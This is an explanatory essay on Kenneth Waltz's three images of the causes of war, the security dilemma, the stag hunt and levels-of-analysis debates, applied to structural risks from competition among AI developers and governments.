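# Waltz's Third Image and the Origins of "Structural" Risk from AI

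## What anarchy means, and why it matters to AI

Structural explanations of war attribute it more to the situation that states share than to the malice or stupidity of any one state. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist, thought that competent leaders who mean no harm can together bring about a disaster that none of them wants. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", which place its main causes in human nature, the internal make-up of states, or the absence of any government above states. He later built a theory on the third.

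Waltz argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that war would always be possible, whether states wanted power or only safety. With nobody above them to keep the peace, states arm and look for allies. Their neighbours see this and do the same, and tension builds among governments that may not be hostile by temperament. Waltz wanted to explain why wars recur among organisations as different as tribes, empires and modern nations. He did not claim to explain why any particular war broke out, which depends on the people and events of the day.

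Writers on artificial intelligence make a parallel claim. A company or government that would prefer to develop AI slowly may decide that doing so is too risky, because a rival may build it first, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), divides the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend; misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically; and structural risks, which arise from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural pressure can push even "well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers into dangerous choices.

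### Anarchy and the state

In the study of international politics, anarchy means that no authority above states can make and enforce rules. Waltz described it as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force". Unlike anarchy in the everyday sense of disorder, it is compatible with a good deal of order. A state, such as France, is an organisation that holds such a monopoly over one territory and the people in it. Google is richer than many states but is not one, because it has to obey the courts and police of the countries where it does business.

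If a French company breaks a contract with another, a judge can order it to pay, and bailiffs can collect the money if it refuses. When one nuclear power breaks an arms treaty with another, the injured state can protest, retaliate or leave the treaty, but it has no police to call. States often obey international courts, but nobody can compel a powerful state that refuses. Realists take much of their picture of anarchy from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* reads him, he accepted that states can give their dealings a legal basis by treaty, but expected them to interpret the rules to their own advantage.

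A great power is one of the few states whose military and economic strength forces every other state to plan around it. There is no official list of great powers. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) traces competition among them over the past 226 years. According to a summary of the article in the magazine India's World, Mearsheimer counts three today: the United States, China as a close second, and Russia as the weakest.

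### Self-help and the security dilemma

A state under anarchy has to look after its own safety, because nobody else has to do it. Realists call this condition self-help. Melos, a small Aegean island, is the standard ancient example. In 416 BCE Athens gave the islanders a choice between surrender and destruction. They appealed to justice, to the gods and to their kinsmen the Spartans, and chose to fight. Sparta sent no help, and Athens destroyed the city. (Ruthlessness did not pay, either. Melos had been no real threat, and Athens went on to lose its war with Sparta.)

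Good relations do not remove the problem. A state with no external authority to turn to "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy", in Waltz's words, which appear in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*. One reason is that leaders who sincerely want to keep things as they are cannot bind their successors to want the same, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

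So states prepare for the worst, and their preparations frighten others. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named this problem the security dilemma. A group that fears attack gathers power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and gather more, and none of them ever has enough to feel entirely safe. Jervis gave a definition that scholars still use, in which the security dilemma exists when many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, while a state has few ways to protect itself that don't alarm other states.

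Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began to build a strong navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a British victory at sea would not let Britain conquer Germany. Jervis judged the British half right. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, so this was not purely a case of two states frightening each other without meaning to, and historical cases seldom are. But the British overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed to Germany.

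Can the dilemma trap states that all want the same thing? Jervis used a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau to show that it can. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If every man keeps to his post they will all eat well, and each of them likes that outcome best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Each hunter therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order:

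1. everyone stays and they catch the stag;
2. he chases a rabbit while the others stay;
3. everyone chases rabbits;
4. he stays while somebody else chases a rabbit.

In the stag hunt, greed doesn't set the hunters against each other. But each hunter will stay only if he expects the others to stay, and he may doubt that one of them understands the plan, can resist a rabbit, or trusts the man beside him. Voicing that doubt makes it worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt him. In international politics, disarmament takes the place of the stag, and a state that disarms while its neighbours stay armed is in the position of a hunter who stays while the others leave.

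Jervis gives a real example of this reasoning in a footnote. A British army memorandum from 1903 examined whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum favoured building the railway, but it omitted the case in which neither country built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

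Officials have reasoned about AI in a similar way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary who knew well that autonomous weapons can fail. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If officials in Beijing hold the same policy, both sides will hold back for exactly as long as each believes the other is doing so.

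### Two kinds of realism

In international relations, realism is the view that competition and conflict shape politics among states more than cooperation does. Classical realists attribute this to human nature. Hans Morgenthau (1904–1980), the most influential of them after the Second World War, believed that people have an inborn desire to dominate and that international politics, like all politics, is a struggle for power. In his theory of structural realism, also called neorealism, Waltz instead assumes only that states want to survive, and he derives their insecurity from anarchy.

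Classical and structural realists can both find support in the war between Athens and Sparta. A classical realist can point to the Athenians, who destroyed Melos and then set off to conquer Sicily, excited by the prospect of glory and gain. A structural realist can point to the Spartans' fear. Thucydides, who wrote the history of the war, held that its real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this aroused in Sparta, and people can feel that kind of fear without any lust for power.

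The two schools also treat power differently. For Waltz it is a means, and a state can have too little or too much of it. Weakness may invite an attack, and great strength may prompt other states to arm and ally against the strong state. A sensible government therefore wants an appropriate amount of power, and in a crisis it puts security first. Waltz drew the contrast with Morgenthau rather sharply, writing that Morgenthau saw power as an end in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morgenthau treated it as both a means and an end. Waltz also conceded that Morgenthau had partly recognized the structural argument that when people compete for scarce goods and no one can arbitrate, a struggle for power will follow even if they want nothing evil.

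Neither view is easy to test. No experiment can establish that all people crave power. Waltz inferred his view from the variety of wars. Many historians blame the First World War on two tightly balanced alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure of threatened states to form an alliance in time. If the supposed causes differ so much and war still recurs, Waltz reasoned, some of the causes must lie in what stays the same. This is suggestive but not proof. Candles, bad wiring and lightning all start house fires, and every fire needs oxygen, but few people would accept oxygen as the explanation.

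The choice between the schools still matters in practice. Better leaders should help a good deal if the problem is ambition, but less if it is anarchy, because they would still face the same neighbours. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the structural view of AI risk. They start from the assumption that in many situations changing one person's behaviour, whether a malicious user's or a careless engineer's, would barely change the level of risk.

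### Who is competing in AI

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind and have much less computing power. The American and Chinese governments also have a stake in the contest. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In September 2026 President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both statements as evidence that a story of a race with China has taken hold in the United States.

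Each company has a government above it, so companies do not live in anarchy, but competition can still push them towards danger. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe relate that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. A government can relieve such pressure with safety rules and liability laws that apply to every firm at once, so that no firm loses by being careful, but governments have no authority above them to do the same.

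Rivalry between countries also affects domestic law. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it would make the country fall behind its competitors. A government with full power to restrain its own developers may therefore choose not to use it because it fears foreign developers it cannot restrain.

The strongest form of that fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers have argued that the first state to build it could dominate all the others. Rendall and colleagues think that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma, and they expect AI to make rivals harder to judge, because nobody can count algorithms the way they count planes or missiles. They are much less sure that the United States and China are racing now. In public, at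 least, China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. So far, AI development lacks the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington has also let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. This evidence cannot rule out a secret programme on either side, but Rendall and colleagues worry more that American talk of a race will take hold and China may then feel compelled to join one.

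## Waltz's three images of the causes of war

Anyone who proposes a way to end war assumes something about what causes it. A campaigner who wants schools to teach children about other nations thinks the cause lies in people's minds, and a president who wants to spread democracy thinks it lies in bad governments. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz tested such proposals by examining the diagnoses behind them, because a remedy for the wrong cause does little good. He compared it to a skilful appendectomy on a patient with infected tonsils.

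Waltz thought of the scheme in 1951, when he was a graduate student at Columbia with a few weeks to read a whole field before an oral examination. He was puzzled that authors who seemed to share a subject reached contradictory conclusions. As he recalled in a 2001 preface, he saw that he could sort them by where they placed the main causes of war: in people, in the make-up of separate states, or in the system of states. He called these "levels of analysis" until his wife suggested "images", a word that suits the way each view filters what its holder notices. For example, most English liberals blamed the First World War on Germany's militarist, authoritarian character, while Goldsworthy Lowes Dickinson blamed the international system. Waltz doubted that studying the data more closely could settle such a dispute, so he examined the reasoning.

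### The first image: human nature

On this view, wars come from selfishness, stupidity and misdirected aggression. Augustine, the early Christian theologian, held that original sin had damaged both human reason and human will. The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza thought that perfectly reasonable people would cooperate without any government, because each would see how much he needed the others. But he also thought that passion usually overcomes reason. Morgenthau's belief in an inborn lust for power belongs to the same tradition.

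These writers were pessimists. Optimists also trace war to human nature, but they think people can be changed. The philosopher William James wanted to draft young people to mine coal, man ships and wash dishes, as an outlet for energies that otherwise went into fighting. Gordon Allport, a psychologist, suggested that delegates to the United Nations should have to walk through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings.

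Waltz objects that the pessimists cannot explain why war breaks out at some times and not others. A cause has to account for a difference, and if people were always at war, or always at peace, nobody would ask why. The great powers of Europe were at peace with one another in 1910 and at war in 1914, but human nature, which the pessimists themselves regard as fixed, was the same in both years. Blaming human nature for war is like a runner saying he lost because he ran too slowly, which is true but doesn't help his coach work out whether the problem was his training, his shoes or how he slept.

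The same human nature must also explain charity, self-sacrifice, and every year of peace. Waltz noticed that the pessimists quietly relied on other causes when they gave practical advice. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr called sin the primary cause of conflict and political arrangements a secondary one. Yet most of his advice to citizens and politicians was about these arrangements, namely which kind of government to prefer and how to check one power with another. Waltz still thought that human failings explain why no political system will ever work perfectly, and he valued the pessimists' warning against expecting too much of reason.

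None of this applies to the optimists, who deny that behaviour is fixed. Waltz's practical objection to them is that they seldom explain how to improve enough people in enough countries at about the same time. If one major country turned pacifist while its rivals did not, the result might be another major war.

### The second image: bad states

If human nature is too general a cause, perhaps some kinds of state are more warlike than others. A shaky government may want a foreign enemy to unite its people. The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin recommended this as a remedy for civil war. In April 1861, days before the American Civil War began, Secretary of State William Seward urged President Lincoln to adopt a vigorous foreign policy that might have included war with Spain and France.

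Nineteenth-century liberals based a political programme on this observation. They reasoned that the people's interest is always in peace, so a government that answers to the people will not start wars. Richard Cobden, a British politician, told an audience in 1849 that the danger of war came from despotic Russia and Austria, and that people who governed themselves would restrain any government that wanted to fight. Within a few years Britain was fighting Russia, which had not attacked it. Cobden opposed the war, and he lost his seat in Parliament in 1857. Liberals also disagreed about what to do with bad states. Cobden wanted to leave them to improve by themselves, while others wanted to free their peoples by force, which Waltz feared could lead to perpetual war for the sake of perpetual peace.

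Socialists defined the bad state differently. Marx and his followers held that a capitalist state governs on behalf of property owners, and that war between such states is an outward form of class struggle. On this view, ending capitalism would end war. Marx expected states to disappear as well, so he never had to decide whether a world of socialist *states* would be peaceful.

The Second International, a federation of socialist parties, resolved in 1907 and again in 1910 that workers and their deputies should do everything they could to prevent a war. On 4 August 1914 the German Social Democrats, the largest of these parties, voted unanimously in parliament to fund Germany's war. Most French and British socialists backed their governments too. The resolutions had allowed wars of defence, and each party believed that its own country was fighting one. The British pointed to the German invasion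 of Belgium, the French were convinced that their government wanted peace, and the Germans feared conquest by Russian despotism. Karl Kautsky, a leading Marxist theorist, had warned in 1907 that even sophisticated people would disagree about who had started a war.

Cowardice and patriotism each played some part in this, but the parties were also in a trap. French socialists doubted that their German comrades could restrain the German government. German socialists feared that if they did restrain it, Russia would conquer Germany. A few weeks before the war, the French socialist Jules Guesde had argued that a general strike would work best in the country with the best-organised workers, and that this country's enemies would then crush it.

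A Marxist can fairly object that these parties operated under capitalist governments, so their failure is weak evidence about how socialist states would behave. Later conflicts between socialist states are more relevant. Yugoslavia broke with the Soviet Union in 1948, as Waltz noted, and communist China invaded communist Vietnam in 1979.

Waltz also had a more general argument, which applies to both liberals and socialists. Even if every state became good, their interests would still conflict, and each would still judge its own case. Rousseau had pointed out that a well-governed republic can enter an unjust war, because a policy may be good for all its citizens but bad for everyone else. Each state would also have to count on all the others to remain good. Rousseau imagined a society of true Christians and concluded that a single hypocrite would get the better of the rest. Waltz wrote in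 2001 that reliable peace among states under anarchy would therefore require "the uniform and enduring perfection of all of them".

### The third image: anarchy and the stag hunt

Waltz's requirement of perfection is demanding, and Rousseau's stag hunt helps show why he set it. The version Waltz retells has five hunters, and a hare instead of the rabbit.

The table keeps Jervis's ranking of the outcomes but reduces the number of hunters to two. The payoff numbers are arbitrary. Each cell lists the first hunter's payoff first.

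| | Second hunter stays | Second hunter chases a hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter stays | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter chases a hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the first hunter's estimate of the chance that the second will stay. If the first hunter stays, he gets 4 when the second stays and nothing otherwise, so staying is worth 4*p* on average. Chasing a hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average. Staying is better only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

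Suppose the hunter thinks his partner is 60 per cent likely to stay. Staying is then worth 2.4 and chasing the hare 2.6, so he chases the hare. He is not greedy, since he would rather have the stag, and he has not miscalculated. He only has to suspect that his partner is making the same calculation about him, not that his partner is greedy.

Cooperation is harder with five hunters, because one deserter is enough to lose the stag. Even if each of a hunter's four companions independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all four stay is about 65.6 per cent. This is just under the two-thirds he needs to stay, so he leaves.

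A chief could change the payoffs by taking 3 from anyone who deserts. Chasing a hare would then be worth 0 if the partner stays and −1 if he does not, so each hunter would do better to stay, whatever he expects the other to do. Governments enforce cooperation among their citizens in this way, but nobody does so among states. The hunters can still succeed without a chief. If both are at their posts, neither gains by leaving, but if both are chasing hares, neither gains by going back alone, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

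To extend the argument from hunters to countries, Waltz needed the further premise that a state can count as a single actor. He admitted that a state is an abstraction, but argued that on some questions of foreign policy a country has to take a single position, and that citizens who disagree usually go along, out of loyalty or because they lack the force to change the decision. The rest of the argument is much the same as it was for the hunters. Each state judges its own grievances and must be ready for the others to use force. Rousseau thought that many offensive wars were precautions, begun by rulers who expected an attack later and preferred to choose the moment themselves.

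### Did Waltz misread Rousseau?

Behr and Heath, in *Misreading in IR theory and ideology critique* (2009), argue that Waltz strongly misread the classical authors, Rousseau most of all. Karman, in *International Anarchy Revisited*, also finds that Waltz misinterpreted some of the texts on which he built the third image. Michael Williams objected to the weight Waltz put on the stag hunt, which Rousseau set at an immature stage of human development.

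Rousseau's texts leave room for argument, since his ideas on war are scattered through books and fragments, some of them lost, as Stanley Hoffmann observed in *Rousseau on War and Peace*. Hoffmann took Rousseau's remedy for war to be the reform of states. Waltz thought this reading so mistaken that he spent two pages of his next major book, in 1979, rejecting it. Yet some passages that Waltz himself quotes give Hoffmann a little support, because they complain about bad government. Rousseau wrote that kings care only about extending their rule abroad and making it more absolute at home, and that their ministers need wars to make themselves indispensable.

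Clarkson, in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (2025), defends Waltz by looking past the stag hunt to the rest of Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. The first people Rousseau imagines are solitary and peaceable. They want to stay alive, and they dislike seeing others suffer. Then floods or earthquakes push them closer together. They begin to meet regularly, differences in strength start to matter, and they learn to think about the future and to fear it. Their original nature is innocent, and conflict grows out of the change in their situation. This is close to what Waltz took from the book. But Clarkson's defence also complicates the theory, because people with no sense of the future would have no reason to worry about what a neighbour might do later, so anarchy by itself is not enough to make them compete.

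If the critics are right, Waltz cannot claim Rousseau as a forerunner, but the logic of the stag hunt does not depend on what Rousseau meant by it.

### Permissive and efficient causes

The hunters' problem shows how war is possible among states that would all prefer peace, but it does not explain why any particular war starts. Waltz distinguished two kinds of cause. An *efficient* cause brings on a given war, such as a king's vanity or a government's desire for a neighbour's province. A *permissive* cause is a condition that lets such motives lead to war. Anarchy is a permissive cause because nothing under it prevents war.

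Waltz compared this to bank robbery. Wanting a million dollars does not make a person rob a bank, but if the police became much weaker, more of the people who want a million dollars would try it. The weakness of the police would explain the rise in robberies, but we would still have to ask about the two men to explain why one robbed a bank and his neighbour did not.

In some wars the causes are hard to separate. A government may attack a rival that has done it no harm because it expects the rival to be too strong in ten years. Its fear is the efficient cause, but it is afraid only because no authority will protect it later.

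Waltz concluded that an adequate account needs all three images. Whether one state attacks another depends on location, size, power, interests, history and type of government, and most of these have nothing to do with anarchy. Without the first and second images, he wrote, "there can be no knowledge of the forces that determine policy", and without the third it is impossible to judge what those forces will do. In the 1930s, Hitler became more belligerent as the Western democracies became more inclined to peace. An observer who studied only the democracies would have predicted a safer Europe. Studying only anarchy would not have shown that the danger had grown between 1926 and 1936, because Europe was anarchic in both years.

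The common summary that Waltz dismissed human nature and domestic politics is therefore too strong, though it has some basis. He called Rousseau's explanation of war among states "in broad outline, the final one", and Clarkson thinks that Waltz went further in his 1979 theory, making the structure of the system an efficient cause in its own right. In 1959, however, Waltz criticized remedies based on the third image as harshly as those based on the other two. If anarchy permits war, the logical remedy is a world government, but he thought this unattainable. He also warned that people might die in the attempt to unite, or succeed and find life under the new government worse than death.

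### Does anarchy explain more than human nature does?

If a constant cannot explain why there is sometimes war and sometimes peace, anarchy seems to explain it no better than human nature does, since Europe was just as anarchic in 1910 as in 1914.

Waltz treated anarchy as a permissive cause, which explains why wars keep recurring, and left their timing to efficient causes. This is a fair defense, but Augustine could defend sin as a cause of war in the same way. Waltz himself conceded that people of an entirely different nature would not need political control at all, which makes human nature a permissive cause too.

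A better reply is that anarchy does vary if we compare places instead of years, because it exists between states but mostly not within them. John Jay and Alexander Hamilton, whom Waltz cites, argued in the 1780s that the thirteen American states should unite because they would fight one another if they formed separate confederations. The states did unite, but they still fought a very bloody war from 1861 to 1865. One could reply that the federal government had lost effective control of the South by then. But if every government that suffers a civil war counts as ineffective, the claim that effective government prevents war is true by definition and explains nothing. Waltz recognized this danger and called such statements airtight tautologies.

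Rolf, in *What's wrong with these pictures?* (2025), accuses Waltz of using the test in both directions. According to Rolf, Waltz argued in 1959 that human agency could not explain the variation between war and peace because agency was constant, and in 1979 that it could not explain the constant recurrence of war because agency varied. The two arguments are compatible if the first is about when wars happen and the second is about why they recur. But then the argument about 1910 and 1914 gives no reason to prefer anarchy to human nature as the explanation for recurrence. The stag hunt offers a more promising reason to prefer anarchy, because it shows how people who are not especially wicked could end up in conflict. Suganami, in *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), also finds conceptual and logical errors in Waltz's argument for his conclusion about anarchy.

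### The democratic peace

Established democracies have rarely if ever fought wars against one another, though they have often fought other states. This pattern, known as the democratic peace, is a problem for Waltz's argument because it suggests that the type of government meets his own standard for a cause. Anarchy is the same for every pair of states, so if pairs of democracies stay at peace and other pairs do not, the type of government would account for the difference.

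Waltz answered in 2001 that the democratic peace is "a thesis, or a purported fact, but not a theory". Democracies may have stayed at peace with each other for reasons other than democracy. For much of the period since 1945, most of the rich democracies shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, and a protector, the United States. Waltz also feared that if governments believed democracy was the only peaceful form of state, they could see any means of spreading it as justified, including war.

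His demand for perfection is harder to defend. France and Britain are far from perfect, yet nobody now expects them to fight each other. Perfection may be necessary to guarantee peace, but much less may be enough to make war rare. Waltz allowed in 1959 that some forms of state might be more peaceful than others. In the stag hunt, the first hunter had to be only a little more than two-thirds sure that his partner would cooperate. If democracies can judge one another's intentions more easily, two of them could reach that level of trust with no authority above them.

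Waltz could reply that the answer depends on the stakes. In the table, a hunter whose partner deserts him goes hungry and gets 0. If he instead lost 10, because desertion exposed him to something worse than hunger, he would have to be more than 92 per cent sure of his partner before he stayed at his post. A state that risks conquest may consider its potential loss even greater.

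## The levels-of-analysis problem

The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of states, while Waltz's argument about anarchy concerns all states together, so it is not obvious how far evidence about one bears on claims about the other. The American political scientist J. David Singer made this sort of difficulty a topic in its own right in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961), where he asked whether scholars should study the international system or the states in it. Singer complained that most of his colleagues switched between levels without noticing.

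### The system or the states?

Singer wanted a model to describe the world accurately, explain it and predict what would happen next. He accepted that no description is free of distortion. A Mercator map stretches the lands near the poles, and some polar maps stretch the lands near the equator, but each is useful for some purposes. Explanation mattered most to him, and he was willing to give up some accuracy for it. He thought prediction was the least demanding of the three, since someone who doesn't know how an engine works can still predict that a car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator.

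Describing the international system as a whole reveals patterns that can't be seen by looking at individual states, such as how often alliances form and collapse or how long a particular balance of power lasts. But the system is too large to describe in much detail, and describing individual states gives a closer view.

Singer thought the system level did worse at explanation. People tend to overestimate the influence of whatever they study, so scholars of the system are likely to exaggerate its effect on states and overlook their effect on it. They must also assume that states are much alike. Singer's example was Morgenthau's assumption that all statesmen think in terms of "interest defined as power". This is too simple if interest is defined narrowly, because governments want different things, and it explains very little if interest is defined broadly enough to cover everything they want.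 Assuming that states are alike treats them like billiard balls, identical on the inside and moved only by collisions. A scholar who never looks inside states can show that a certain pressure usually comes before a certain response, but not that the pressure caused it.

A study of separate states can fill in the missing steps, such as who made the decision, what they wanted and how they saw the danger. Singer observed that a man who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever he believes about gravity, but his beliefs strongly influence whether he steps out.

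The corresponding risk is to exaggerate the differences between states, and then to see virtues at home and vices abroad. Singer called this "Ptolemaic parochialism", after the ancient astronomer who put the earth at the centre of the universe. He thought most American textbooks published since 1945 had this flaw and could have passed for studies of American foreign policy. An American who attributed his own country's haste in AI to necessity and China's to ambition would be making the same mistake.

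Singer judged the state level better than the system level for explanation and about equal to it for prediction, but he did not say which was better overall. He advised scholars to choose a level before starting a study and stay with it, because findings from different levels cannot be combined directly. For example, a scholar of the system might find that it tends to divide into two camps when its two strongest members are in conflict, while a scholar of states might find that a powerful state in conflict with an equal presses its weaker neighbours to join its side. These findings describe the same events, and one may even follow from the other, but somebody has to work out the connection, since the weaker neighbours might refuse.

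### Waltz's objection

Singer had reviewed *Man, the State, and War* in 1960, under a title that called Waltz's three images "levels of analysis", the very phrase that Waltz had dropped. In his 2001 preface, Waltz explained why he thought "image" the more accurate word. People who think in terms of levels, he wrote, easily come to believe that they may pick whichever one seems to fit the subject and suits their fancy. (He had changed the word before Singer's article appeared, so this explanation may owe something to their later disagreement.)

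Singer treats a level of analysis as the investigator's choice, which can be more or less useful, while Waltz treats it as a claim about where the main causes operate, which can be wrong. Writers on AI risk have similarly disagreed over whether "structural" refers to one category of risk or a perspective on all of them.

Waltz criticised Singer's position in the fourth chapter of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that outcomes depend on the situation of states as well as on their characters, so peaceful governments may fail to bring peace and aggressive ones may fail to cause trouble. If very different states behave alike in the same position, studying their separate characters won't explain the similarity, and a scholar who wants to explain it has to study the position, whatever methods he prefers.

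This is a little unfair to Singer, who said the choice must not rest on whim or habit. It also depends on the factual premise that different states behave alike in similar positions. The more democracy itself explains the democratic peace, the weaker that premise becomes.

Waltz did not deny that his theory treated states as billiard balls, ignoring their internal workings. He called his assumption that states seek to survive "a radical simplification made for the sake of constructing a theory". He modeled his approach on economics, where a theory of markets can treat every firm as simply seeking profit. He thought a study of government departments could no more replace a theory of states than a theory of the firm could replace a theory of the market.

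Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, accepts the distinction between firms and markets but finds economists less settled about their levels of analysis than Waltz supposed. Many grew dissatisfied with treating the firm as a black box and began to study how its internal incentives affect its behaviour. After inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which standard macroeconomic theory could not explain, an influential school tried to rebuild that theory from assumptions about individual behaviour.

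Ray still defends simple assumptions, because even a few about each state generate a great many possible interactions, and more realistic assumptions would soon make the problem unmanageable. He suggests assuming that leaders want above all to stay in power, which is slightly richer than Waltz's assumption. Such leaders have to watch both voters and foreign armies, so the assumption lets a scholar connect domestic and international causes.

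### Three problems with one name

Much of the confusion comes from using "levels of analysis" for different problems. As Ray points out, Singer was mainly asking which actor or group a study should describe and explain, while Waltz was asking where the causes lie. These questions can have different answers. In the Uber crash, for example, the thing to explain is one team's decision to switch off the emergency brake, but part of the pressure came from competing firms. Someone who studies a single firm may therefore find an important cause outside it.

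Separating these two questions makes it easier to see when levels can be combined. An explanation of one event can draw on causes at several levels, as Waltz's did in 1959. Ray cites a statistical study in which Oneal and Russett estimated how likely two states were to get into a military dispute, taking into account how democratic the two states were and how democratic the world was on average. It is harder to combine findings about different things, such as states in one study and the whole system in another, and this is what Singer warned about.

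The remaining problem is whether a finding about groups also holds for their members. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed how wrong such an inference can be. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 to +1. Robinson found a weak positive correlation, 0.118, between being born abroad and being illiterate among individual Americans. When he compared the percentages for whole states, the correlation was −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely than other Americans to be able to read. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 paper on method in epidemiology, gives a more extreme, invented example in which two variables have a correlation of 0.998 across group averages and roughly zero across individuals.

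The same thing can happen with war. Imagine a world of eight states in which democracies never fight each other. Each year, any two autocracies have a 1 per cent chance of going to war with each other, and any democracy and autocracy have a 2 per cent chance. The table shows the expected number of wars per century as more states become democratic.

| Democracies | Autocracies | Pairs of democracies | Mixed pairs | Pairs of autocracies | Expected wars per century |
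|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When three of the states become democracies, the expected number of wars per century rises from 28 to 40, because a democracy and an autocracy fight each other more often than two autocracies do. Every state in this mixed world can expect 10 wars, so the higher total doesn't mean that democracies are more warlike than autocracies. Each democracy can expect 2 wars with each of the five autocracies. Each autocracy can expect 6 wars with the three democracies and 4 with the other four autocracies.

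The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In this example, the first three new democracies make the world less peaceful, but someone who knew that democracies never fight each other might expect every new one to make it more peaceful.

The chances of war in the example are arbitrary, but Maoz and Abdolali reported a rather similar pattern in real data in 1989. According to Ray, they found the democratic peace among pairs of states, but democracies were no less prone to conflict overall than other states. They also found that more disputes occurred when democracies made up a larger share of the system. Ray sees no contradiction between these findings.

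Later studies of the whole system disagreed. Gleditsch and Hegre argued that war should first rise and then fall as democracy spreads, and found some preliminary evidence that it does. Mitchell and colleagues found no such curve, though they admitted that their method would have had trouble detecting one. Crescenzi and Enterline's results nearly always changed with the period or region they studied. Ray thinks totals are the wrong measure because they hide who attacked whom. He would count attacks by democracies on autocracies separately from attacks in the other direction.

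Singer compared only systems and states, and Waltz's images have no separate place for pairs of states. John Vasquez, quoted by Ray, considers pairs the most important level. The security dilemma is a reason to take them seriously, since one state's arms can frighten a particular neighbour and leave others unconcerned. Scholars have proposed many other schemes since 1961. In *Levels*, Onuf (1995) asks which of them best represents the field, and whether a field divided into levels faithfully represents the world.

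### Agents and structures

The questions so far, about how to study states and the system or how much each explains, take both as given. The agent-structure problem is about how they come to be what they are. In social theory, an "agent" is an actor. People and organisations act for their own purposes, and their actions maintain or change social arrangements. But those arrangements also shape what people can do, and often what they want. It is difficult to build a theory that accounts for both.

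The political scientist Alexander Wendt brought this problem into the study of international politics in 1987. He thought that the leading theories each addressed only half of it. Waltz took for granted that the world was made up of states that wanted to survive, so he could not explain why such states existed. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein began with a capitalist world economy that assigned countries their roles, and he had trouble explaining where that economy came from.

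Wendt argued instead that agents and structures make each other. A man can be a master only where there are slaves and rules about owning them, and the rules last only while enough people act on them. Similarly, part of what makes France a sovereign state is that other governments treat it as one, and the practice of sovereignty survives because governments keep doing this.

Martin Hollis and Steve Smith treated the agent-structure problem much as if it were the levels problem under another name, and Wendt (1992), in *Levels of analysis vs. agents and structures*, objected. One reason to keep the problems apart is that the same thing can be an agent in one setting and a structure in another. The German government sees France as an actor with a policy, while a junior official in Paris sees the French state as a set of offices and rules that were there before he arrived and that limit what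 he can do. A scholar who settled on a single level, as Singer advised, would still have to explain how the official and the rules affect each other.

The idea also applies to companies competing to build AI. A company that hurries a release because it fears its rivals is responding to race pressure, and the release gives those rivals a reason to hurry. The pressure is real for each company, but it consists largely of the companies' own actions and their expectations of one another.

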